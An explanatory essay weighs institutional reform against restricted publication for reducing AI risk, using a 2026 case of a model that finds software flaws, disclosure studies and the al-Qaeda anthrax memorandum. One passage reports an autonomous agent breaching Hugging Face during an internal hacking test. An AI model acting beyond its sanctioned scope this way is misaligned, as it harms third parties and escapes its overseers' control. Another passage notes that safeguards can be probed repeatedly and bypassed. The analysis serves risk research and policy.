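# Institutional reform and restricted publication as ways to reduce risk from AI

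## What are the two strategies, and how is each supposed to reduce risk?

Institutional reform and information restriction are two strategies for reducing risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Reform changes the laws, incentives and budgets that keep governments, companies and researchers from acting on a danger. Restriction keeps technical detail about the danger from people who would misuse it. Both strategies are older than AI. Nuclear physicists had to ask what they should publish, and biologists ask the same about the genomes of lethal viruses. The two strategies can support each other, but they can also conflict, because the detail that helps an attacker is often what a regulator or a software maintainer needs.

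A case from 2026 shows where each strategy applies. By April, Anthropic, a US AI developer, had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anyone with the model could use it to attack those systems or to repair them. The company had to decide whom to tell and in how much detail.

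Anthropic kept the model off general release and gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It described a few flaws that maintainers had already patched, such as a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the text of a finding. The hash does not reveal the finding, but the company can use it later to prove that it had already made the finding. Anthropic said that publishing the details would have been irresponsible because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet.

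### Institutional constraints and reform

Anthropic also talked to US officials about the model. Even when a company is candid, a government may lack the power to inspect the model, the staff to test it or the money to pay them. An institutional constraint is a rule, incentive or shortage that stops an institution from reducing a danger it could otherwise reduce. Institutional reform is a change that relaxes such constraints. Four kinds come up repeatedly with AI.

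The most obvious obstacle is a lack of legal authority. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, tried for weeks to get access to Mythos and failed. A Commission spokesperson said it would secure access if needed once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a later model, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. But the new powers cannot fully explain this access, because on 1 June, two months before they began, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic would let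 ENISA into its partner programme.

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 told US agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Officials who suspect that a model is dangerous can therefore ask for access but cannot use the framework to require it.

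An agency can also know too little. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, learned something of how Mythos worked by talking with Anthropic, but had no chance to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute did test it, and acted on what it found. Outsiders can lack information even when companies publish their safety policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the capability levels at which companies promise extra safeguards. It found that companies define these levels differently and often rely on private tests, so a third party struggles to verify whether a model has crossed one.

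Institutions can also lack money or expertise. The US government's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, is a small division of the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. A House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

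Finally, some rules penalise testing, reporting or cooperation. A researcher who tests a commercial model for dangerous behaviour may breach the provider's terms of use and lose their account or be sued. An employee who reports a danger may breach a confidentiality agreement, and rival companies that agree to delay a risky product may break competition law. Reform here mostly means legal protection. The American Leadership in AI Act, a package of US proposals from April 2026, includes support for AI whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Competition can have a similar effect without any rule. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker triggers for its safeguards, the others come under pressure to match it.

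Relaxing a constraint on defenders can mean placing a new duty on developers. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. According to MeriTalk, the review period would be 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30.

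Deregulating developers is usually different from institutional reform, and it can even constrain other institutions. The FRONTIER Act, another US bill, would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers over outside audits and incident reports, though Broadband Breakfast notes that a later outline would keep the more protective state laws. Such a bar spares developers some paperwork but takes authority away from states. Because developers are institutions too, lifting a rule from them does count as institutional reform when the rule had kept them from reducing a danger. An exemption from competition law for safety agreements would be one example.

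### Information hazards and restriction

The case for restricting publication starts from the observation that true information can do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, introduced the usual term for this idea. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. He distinguished several types by what spreads, and three of them matter most for AI.

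A data hazard is specific information that could be used to cause harm. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In the Mythos case, it would be working attack code for an unpatched flaw. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without such details. The idea that fission could power a bomb may be enough to guide a capable team, and demonstrating that something is possible encourages others to attempt it. Anthropic's announcement that its model had chained several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine encouraged rival developers in this way, even without the code.

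An attention hazard can exist even when every fact is already public. Somebody who wants to do harm must search among countless methods, and public concern about one method shortens the search. In Bostrom's example, an adversary may infer from a debate about defence against viral attacks that viruses are more promising than explosives. A run of news stories about AI-assisted hacking could similarly turn a criminal towards it who had been planning some other fraud.

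Withholding a file addresses only the data hazard. A laboratory that announces it is withholding a dangerous file has already spread the idea and drawn attention to it. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. He thought that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing, that more information sometimes solves the problem, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests. His paper lists mechanisms without estimating how common or serious each one is.

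Information restriction means withholding, delaying or limiting access to technical detail, by norm, contract or law. The form most familiar from computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Tiered access gives people different amounts of detail or capability, depending on their need and how far the provider trusts them. Anthropic has used both for Mythos, and since 6 October 2026 it has offered security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, according to Anthropic.

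### The range of disclosure

Between saying nothing and handing out a working weapon lie many intermediate steps. For a dangerous AI capability they run roughly as follows, each leaving an attacker less to do:

- Silence. Outsiders do not learn that the capability exists.
- A warning. The laboratory says that a danger exists and perhaps who should prepare, but gives no method.
- Results. Readers learn how well the system performs. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found that Mythos Preview completes expert-level cybersecurity tasks over 70% of the time.
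- Code. Readers get the programs behind the result, which a skilled person can rerun and adapt.
- Weights. These are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. With open weights, anyone can download, run and modify it.
- A ready-made tool. The user needs little skill, because somebody else has already turned the capability into a product.

The list orders disclosures by content, but how much control the developer keeps also matters. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) set out six levels of access to a whole system: fully closed, released in stages, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. A hosted model may be the easiest to use, but its provider can watch for misuse and cut users off. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Solaiman also distinguished material that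 helps outsiders analyse a model's risks, such as evaluation results, from material that helps them rebuild it, such as training code. A laboratory can therefore publish a good deal about a model's risks without releasing what others need to rebuild it.

Developers can also release a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied possible harms between releases. A staged release works only while the unreleased parts stay private. When Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to Solaiman.

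One contributor to *Informational hazards*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, suggests choosing whichever of these disclosure options most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. The rule is sensible but hard to apply without a view of who the bad actors are and when publication helps attackers more than defenders.

### Three kinds of bad actor

Criminals and terrorists form the largest and most varied group. Many have little technical skill and could not reconstruct a method that a laboratory withheld, so restricting publication is most likely to work against them. But they may also learn the most from public warnings, since they have no intelligence service to tell them what is possible.

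Hostile states are few, but they have laboratories, spies and patience. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sponsors of past cyberattacks. Withholding details from a state with strong researchers may only delay it, and the state may steal anything a company has not secured.

Reckless developers build or release a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, and other people then misuse it or it causes an accident, even if the developers meant no harm. One such developer can undo the caution of all the others. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, makes this point about Mythos, arguing that holding a product back works only if no one else builds the same thing. It cites a Stanford index in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on a popular leaderboard. The underlying issue is counterfactual possession, which means that someone would have obtained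 the knowledge even without the publication.

### Counting attacks

A simple formula shows where each strategy acts. For one type of attack over one year:

expected successful attacks = number of people with a motive × share of them that tries × share of those with the know-how × chance of success against the defences

Know-how here includes having a tool that supplies it, such as a capable model without safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have a motive, 1 in 100 of them tries each year, 1 in 20 of those who try has the know-how, and 1 in 5 of their attacks succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is then one a year. If restricting publication halves the share with the know-how, that number falls to 0.5. If a public warning triples the share who try, but also leads to repairs that cut the chance of success to 1 in 20, it falls to 0.75.

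Openness affects in two ways the share of people who try to cause harm. The alerting effect is that more people try when they learn that a harm is possible or a target is weak. The deterrent effect is that fewer people try when they see that attempts are likely to fail or bring punishment.

| | Share that tries | Share with the know-how | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information restriction | may rise if secrecy signals value | falls, unless attackers learn elsewhere | may rise if defenders lack the detail too |
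| Institutional reform | may fall if attackers notice better defences or enforcement | falls where a regulator can delay or limit a release | falls as defenders find and fix weaknesses |
| Alerting effect | rises | little change, unless the warning carries a usable idea | no direct change |
| Deterrent effect | falls | no direct change | no direct change |

None of the four much changes the number of people with a motive, which depends on greed, grievance and state policy. Because the factors multiply, a strategy that drives any one of them close to zero nearly eliminates the attack, whatever the others are. It also follows that a reform achieves little against an attack that almost nobody knows how to carry out. This matters for any numerical comparison of the two strategies.

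Published risk models use formulas similar to this one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them. All four factors contributed to the increases, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

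Anterola and colleagues add a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. It is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights, because users can remove their safeguards. On the paper's central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-API level to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos below $1 billion a year. The researchers chose the inputs themselves as illustrations, so the figure is best read as an indication of how strict tiered access might have to be.

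Those two models include damage, which the formula for attacks leaves out. One attack that cripples a power grid is worse than fifty small frauds, so each type of attack needs its own calculation and estimate of harm.

The formula also covers only deliberate misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. The breach did not require an outside attacker with a motive, so it would still have happened if the first factor had been zero. Accidents and loss of control need a different model that starts from how often a system acts outside its instructions and how often somebody catches it. Murray and colleagues intend their broader method to cover loss of control, although they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks.

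## When does publishing technical detail help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a technical detail can raise the share of would-be attackers who have the know-how, but it can also lower their chance of success, because defenders read the same publication. Which effect is larger depends on the field. A software company can often repair a published flaw within weeks, while no city has an adequate defence against a nuclear bomb, however much its engineers know about building one. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this comparison the offence–defence balance of knowledge, meaning the relative benefit a piece of knowledge gives attackers and defenders in a particular situation.

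They wrote during the debate over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, when both sides were borrowing ideas from computer security, and they asked whether those ideas applied to AI. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. Research may therefore still be worth publishing even if doing so harms security.

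### What attackers gain

Publishing a technical detail adds little danger if attackers would probably have learned it anyway. They might discover it themselves or get it from other attackers, and one attacker with the skill to discover it can pass it on to many people who could never have discovered it themselves.

Researchers often justify publishing a result by saying that another group might publish it next month. Shevlane and Dafoe think this reason should not count, because every group can use it, and together they then release what each might have withheld. They want researchers to ask what decision the whole field should make. This is good advice for a field that can coordinate, but it is less persuasive for a laboratory whose rival will certainly publish. Holding back alone then only delays the release, although a month may be enough to repair something.

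Attackers must also be able to understand and use what they read. Some never read research papers or could not follow them. Others understand a paper but lack the equipment, money or additional knowledge to use it. Defensive research can also help attackers, because the design of a detection system may show how to evade it.

Publication therefore helps attackers of middling ability most, because they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Roughly, an attacker's gain is the chance that they can use the published knowledge minus the chance that they would have had it anyway. In an invented example, a novice with a 2% chance of using a paper and no chance of working out its contents alone gains 2 percentage points. A state laboratory with chances of 95% and 90% gains 5 points, and a trained engineer with chances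 of 60% and 10% gains 50.

Which attackers benefit from a publication depends on what researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an insight, even very capable attackers gain from reading it. Working attack code also helps people with hardly any skill. In AI, a paper's central idea helps strong teams that had not thought of it, and the code helps weaker teams that could not have written it. Model weights matter most to those who cannot afford the computing power for training. A laboratory that publishes all three therefore helps several groups of attackers. Publishing only the idea helps mainly the strongest, though other researchers may soon turn it into tools that weaker attackers can use.

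### What defenders gain

Defenders may also already know what is published. They learn nothing new from a warning about the one obvious way to misuse a technology, but a report of one hidden weakness among thousands can be valuable. They need the skill to apply such information too, and small organisations are often less skilled than their attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people will look for a solution once they know of the problem. Publication can bring in academics and independent engineers whom the discoverers would never have thought to contact, but their effort achieves little if no good defence exists. A weakness may be a correctable mistake or part of how the system works. If it cannot be removed, detecting attacks is sometimes enough, but only if the defender can respond in time or punish the attacker afterwards.

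A solution also has to reach everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor, but locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that somebody with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens all its doors. He said there was no simple and completely effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys, which building owners find useful. Workers would have had to alter locks all over the world by hand. Locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to its repair.

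In biology, the effect of publication varies more. Research on a virus can speed up a vaccine, but some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, such as HIV, which still has no vaccine after decades of work. Nuclear engineering is close to the extreme where publication helps only attackers. A centrifuge design helps a country make bomb material but does nothing to improve a bunker, so it would have favoured attack even if every government had received it on the same day. Shevlane and Dafoe note, however, that a country with its own bomb can deter attack by threatening to retaliate.

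### Why AI may be harder to patch than software

Publishing details of software flaws is unusually favourable to defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws without help from a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI research often lacks such easy fixes, because AI can imitate people and so exploits how people deal with each other.

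In one example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because employees recognise their colleagues by voice. That habit is useful, and no software update can remove it. Researchers could warn people to distrust what they hear, but those who followed the advice would also distrust genuine calls.

Publishing a model is often defended as a way to help others build detectors for its output, but an attacker with a copy of a detector can use it to discard the output it would catch. When researchers filtered articles this way from Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that the threat could be studied, the ones that got through were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. Detection may also be impractical even when it works. A system that listened for cloned voices would have to monitor private calls and would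 sometimes flag real voices.

Shevlane and Dafoe also suspect that defenders would often have the knowledge anyway, because large technology companies employ many AI researchers and so are more likely than most criminals to discover a method independently. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and in a larger fraction than in computer security. They argue from the features of the two fields and did not measure attacks or repairs.

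Since 2020 AI has also become good at finding software flaws, which complicates the contrast. The weaknesses that Claude Mythos Preview found are ordinary bugs, and maintainers can patch each one. Publishing the model is a different decision from publishing a bug. A patch eventually makes a published bug harmless, but attackers with a copy of the model can keep using it to find bugs in new software, and no patch can remove that ability. Defenders can use the same model, so the balance depends on which side searches faster and how quickly defenders fix what they find.

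### Secrecy and repeated attacks

A computer security slogan says there is "no security through obscurity", but armies hide their minefields. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) reconciles the two views with the example of a pit on a path, covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but anyone who jumps clear will walk around the pit next time and can tell friends where it is. Secrecy therefore protects best against a first attack, and loses its value as attackers make more attempts, learn from them and share what they have learned.

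In much of computer security, attackers can easily try again and again. By 2001 the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks on its computers each month. Someone studying a popular program can test attacks on one copy after another, while strangers around the world do the same and post their results. Swire also noticed a problem for defenders. If millions of users have to install a repair, the company cannot explain it to all of them without revealing the flaw to hackers.

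A defender can sometimes make what attackers learned from earlier attacks useless, for instance by randomly filling in old pit traps and digging new ones. Secrecy about surveillance lasts longer than secrecy about traps, because a burglar who passes a hidden camera doesn't learn where it is. Encryption combines publication with secrecy, since its designers publish the mathematical method for anyone to try to break, and each user keeps only a key secret.

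Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorted cases by how much disclosure helps each side. Disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little with open-source software, and does the reverse with a military base. He called cases where both sides gain a lot "information sharing" and cases where neither does "public domain". An army can tell its own soldiers about a weakness and order them to fix it, but disclosure is more useful when there are many defenders, nobody commands them, and they cannot all be reached privately. Swire also thought that secrecy helps more often than open-source advocates admit, because attackers do not always know about a flaw already and openness does not always produce a better defence.

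Aitel (2004), a security specialist writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, objected that attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire replied that they cannot always do so when the program runs on someone else's system. The exchange applies to AI models. Users of a hosted model can try thousands of prompts and circulate the ones that get past its safeguards, until the developer cuts them off. With open weights, an attacker can test the safeguards in private without limit. Swire's reasoning suggests that keeping the safeguards' design secret gives only short-lived protection for hosted models and very little for open-weight models.

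It also suggests that secrecy protects better where each attempt at an attack is slow and expensive. An attacker who needs a laboratory, materials and weeks of work for every trial cannot learn by repeated probing as a hacker does, and may attract attention.

### Searching for weaknesses

Swire's account concerns defences that already exist, but often neither side yet knows where the weaknesses are. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) built two models of a government that holds information useful to both terrorists and defenders. The first deals with general information, such as data on communication networks, that anyone can analyse to find unknown weaknesses.

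The government first decides how much information to release. Then the government and the terrorists both search, period after period, through a limited set of possible targets. More information speeds up both searches. Each further period gives the terrorists a chance to find a more valuable target, but it also uses up their resources and lets the government find and defend more weaknesses. Eventually these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of searching, and the terrorists attack the best target they have found.

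Whether publishing technical detail helps depends on how quickly each side finds weaknesses. If the government finds and fixes them much faster, terrorists do better to attack early, and they seldom reach a high-value target. If the terrorists are much faster, publishing anything makes matters worse. Between these extremes, the case for publishing gets stronger as the government's advantage grows. Shapiro and Siegel thought the government usually has the advantage, because it can draw on universities and companies, while a small underground group has hardly any capacity for research.

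Two researchers used public data on fingerprint readers to show that known terrorists could evade US border checks by presenting poor-quality prints. Their remedy was to scan more fingers whenever the prints were poor, and officials began to adopt a version of it. An attacker could have found the same weakness from the same data. Terrorists sometimes learn from open publications. A chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo reportedly worked out how to make a nerve agent only after finding a missing piece of information in a chemistry magazine.

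AI tools may undermine two of this model's assumptions. Shapiro and Siegel assumed that terrorists do not get much better at finding high-value targets over time, and pointed out that most cells had failed to invent truly new methods. An attacker who can buy access to a steadily improving AI system may get better at both. The model also treats discovering a weakness and fixing it as one step. If AI helps defenders find flaws faster than they can repair them, the speed of repair will limit how quickly they can protect themselves.

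### Revealing a known weakness

The second model starts after the search, when the government knows of a weakness and has to decide whether to reveal it. Release makes it more likely that attackers know about the target, but it can also improve the defence. Leaving out political costs and assuming that attackers who know of the weakness will try to use it, the calculation is short:

expected loss = chance that attackers know of the weakness × chance that their attack succeeds × damage

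Suppose a successful attack does 1 unit of damage. Without publication, there is a 0.3 chance that attackers know the technical detail, and an attack using it would succeed half the time, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Publication raises the chance that they know to 0.8. If better defence then cuts their success rate to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 0.08, but if it cuts the rate only to 0.4, the loss more than doubles to 0.32. Publication lowers the expected loss only if the success rate falls below 0.15 ÷ 0.8, or just under 0.19.

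What attackers already knew matters as much as the quality of the repair. If there had been a 0.7 chance that they already knew of the weakness, the loss under secrecy would have been 0.35, and even the weak defence would have justified release. Shapiro and Siegel suggest checking whether a casual observer could notice the weakness or find it with an internet search. Anyone can see trains carrying dangerous chemicals near the US Capitol, but learning that airport detectors miss a certain explosive would take substantial research, so officials should keep quiet about the explosive.

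How much publication is likely to help defenders also depends on how an attack causes damage. If most of the harm comes from a failure that spreads through a network, analysts may find a cheap way to add a backup. They have fewer options when the harm comes directly from an explosion on an aircraft. Publicity can also push owners to spend money on protection. US power companies had long known that some of their large transformers would take months to replace, but they became serious about storing spares only after many articles described the problem.

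Deciding whether to publish is harder when there are several targets, because improving the defence of one may send attackers to another that matters more. A defender with more resources can also do more with what it learns from a release, so Shapiro and Siegel found it odd that US security spending and secrecy had both grown so much after 2001.

The example so far assumes that the better defence arrives immediately. Suppose instead that the figures are yearly rates and that repair takes time. Until the repair, attackers have a 0.8 chance of knowing about the weakness and succeed half the time when they do, so losses run at 0.40 a year. After the repair, losses fall to 0.08 a year. Over the first year, release does less harm than secrecy only if defenders finish the repair within about 80 days. Defenders would have longer if losses were counted over more than a year, or if attackers were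 slow to use what they read.

### What the software record shows

Software provides the best data on both delays. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that discoverers announced to everyone at once with flaws they first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms (Mitra and Ransbotham, LSE Business Review), dating from 2006 and 2007 according to Bhattacharya's summary.

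Full disclosure made attacks start earlier, spread faster, and reach more of the firms. It also raised the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack on any given day. But attackers also stopped sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. In an earlier study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2013) analyzed alerts from 960 clients of one security provider and found a slight increase in the share of systems attacked and a slight fall in the total volume of attacks.

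The two researchers took the earlier end as a sign that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, since attackers abandon a method once it stops working. They declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their data cannot settle that question, because an alert records an attempted attack but gives little information about damage. The same number of attempts may do more harm if they come before the patch. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose them, and the flaws they announced publicly may have differed from the others in ways the statistical controls missed.

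Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders. This finding matters more now because thousands of reports from an AI model could keep the number of reported flaws high every month.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimates that disclosure multiplies a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given time by nearly two and a half. For a vendor with a 2% chance each day, disclosure would raise that chance to nearly 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to a little over 20. This large effect supports the claim that vendors delay patches when a flaw isn't public. But disclosure would also leave users exposed during those 20 days, and for however long they then took to install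 the patch.

The patch can itself alert attackers to a flaw. An earlier paper co-written by two of the same researchers, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that secret flaws and published but unpatched flaws both attracted fewer attacks on average than patched ones. A likely reason is that a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack users who have not updated. The averages do not prove this, since patched flaws may also be more serious or better known.

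Together, these studies support giving the vendor a short private warning before publication. They give much less support to indefinite secrecy or to publishing everything on the day of discovery. A fixed deadline keeps most of the pressure on the vendor and reduces the attackers' head start.

### AI and the time to exploitation

That compromise depends on attackers needing some time to turn an announcement into an attack, and they now need less. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time to exploitation, relative to the release of a patch, at 63 days for 2018–19 and five days for 2023. In the worked example, if attackers need 63 days to use a publication, publishing does net harm over the year when defenders take more than about 129 days to make the repair. If attackers need only five days, that limit falls to about 84 days.

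VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, reported that about 32% of the flaws it newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2025 had been attacked on or before the day of disclosure, up from about 24% in 2024. In such cases at least one attacker already knew about the flaw, so publication cannot have caused the first attack, though it may have helped others to join in. Secrecy had also failed to protect any defenders who were waiting for a private warning period to end.

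Neither series isolates the effect of AI. Most of the decline that Mandiant measured came before models could find and exploit serious flaws on their own, so better-organised criminals and a market in secret flaws may explain much of it. Both companies also count only flaws that somebody is known to have exploited. This excludes most flaws, so the averages don't measure how soon a typical announcement leads to an attack.

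There are still good reasons to expect AI to shorten the interval further. A model that can write exploits can also work out what a new patch repaired. With its help, some low-skilled attackers can use technical details that they couldn't have used before, so even short descriptions become more dangerous. AI also makes it more likely that two people will find the same flaw independently, which weakens the case for keeping it secret for long. The backlog of unpatched flaws from Mythos suggests that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

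The right response is probably to spend more on fixing flaws and installing the fixes, and to give maintainers early access to the findings and the tools. Longer secrecy would help only if attackers lacked comparable models, and faster publication only if maintainers could keep up.

### Is know-how the bottleneck in biology?

Hackers can test an idea in seconds, and much of what they need is text. Laboratory work also demands practical skill, so written instructions may be less useful to a beginner. Hong and colleagues tested part of this question in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. Some could use language models, and the others had only the internet.

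Among participants with language models, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is a difference of one person, four compared with five. More than nine in ten failed in each group, which suggests that most of them were not held back by difficulty finding information. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, they had the knowledge but could not apply it.

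The effect of the models is very uncertain because there were so few successes. The researchers pooled results across the separate tasks and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with a language model. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people somewhat or more than doubled their chance of success. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment or guiding someone through a procedure.

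The trial provides limited evidence about the effects of publication, because everyone in the comparison group could search the internet. It measured what language models add to the published literature. Measuring what the literature itself contributes would have required a group without access to it. The trial also did not cover trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and may lack only one piece of specialised knowledge. They are more likely than novices to be in the Goldilocks zone, and a dangerous detail could help them a great deal even if it is useless to almost every novice.

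## Does open discussion of a danger alert bad actors to it?

A technical detail helps somebody who is already trying to do harm. The alerting argument concerns an earlier moment, when that person has not yet settled on a method and a public warning suggests one. It has four steps:

1. Somebody wants to cause serious harm.
2. They have not considered a particular means of doing it.
3. They learn of it from a public warning and decide to try it.
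4. They can carry it out, or can find somebody to do it for them.

A warning causes an extra attack only if it gives the idea to a group that had not already thought of the method and is able to use it. This is true of general warnings as well as detailed instructions. Even a minister's speech with no technical content can be an attention hazard, because it can draw such a group's attention to the method.

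Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to do serious harm and 400 of them have never considered a certain method. If a warning persuades 1 in 20 of those 400 to adopt it, and 1 in 10 of those persuaded can carry it out, the warning creates two capable attackers. If only 50 people had never considered the method, the warning would create an average of 0.25 capable attackers at the same rates.

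Even these figures are probably too high, because the steps are not independent. People with the skill to use a method have usually already heard of it. The exception is an organisation like al-Qaeda in 1999, which had patience and recruits but little scientific knowledge, and could look for a specialist once it had the idea.

### The al-Zawahiri memorandum

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite the weapons' extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that they could be made simply from easily available materials. In *Protecting Sensitive Information*, Boyd (2011) argues for voluntary restraint by journalists and scientists, and cites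 this admission against commentators who assume that terrorists will think of everything by themselves.

The message became public by accident. Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two computers for $1,100 to replace a smashed laptop, according to ArtsJournal (2004). René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna report in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* that the seller claimed the computers were stolen from Atif's office. The seller's claim is weak evidence of where they came from, but letters to al-Zawahiri about the same project also turned up at an unfinished laboratory near Kandahar, which makes a forgery unlikely.

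It is less certain which warning al-Zawahiri had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest a television appearance in November 1997, when William Cohen, the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan too. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he was right, al-Qaeda was responding to news of an attack, which no policy on scientific publication could have suppressed.

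Al-Qaeda also had a committee for weapons of mass destruction from the early 1990s, and bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Its leaders therefore already wanted these weapons, and the warnings at most steered them towards biological and chemical ones. Al-Zawahiri may have overstated even that influence, since he was writing to a colleague whose support he needed.

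The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and al-Qaeda recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist. Rauf travelled to Europe and visited a high-security laboratory. He then reported that he had failed to obtain either a dangerous strain of anthrax or a vaccine, and asked for more money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it, and Malaysian police arrested him that December.

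The memorandum is good evidence that public warnings can lead a hostile organisation to take up a method, but al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first estimated. But Rauf and Sufaat lacked materials, money and expertise, and the invasion ended their work before anyone could learn whether more time would have helped.

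The warnings that impressed al-Zawahiri were also misleading. They included the claim that such weapons were easy to make, which was not true for al-Qaeda. An official who exaggerates how easy an attack would be, perhaps to win money for defence, may therefore do more to alert attackers than one who describes the difficulties. Exaggeration could also waste an attacker's effort, though $4,000 is a small amount to divert.

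### Ideas and instructions

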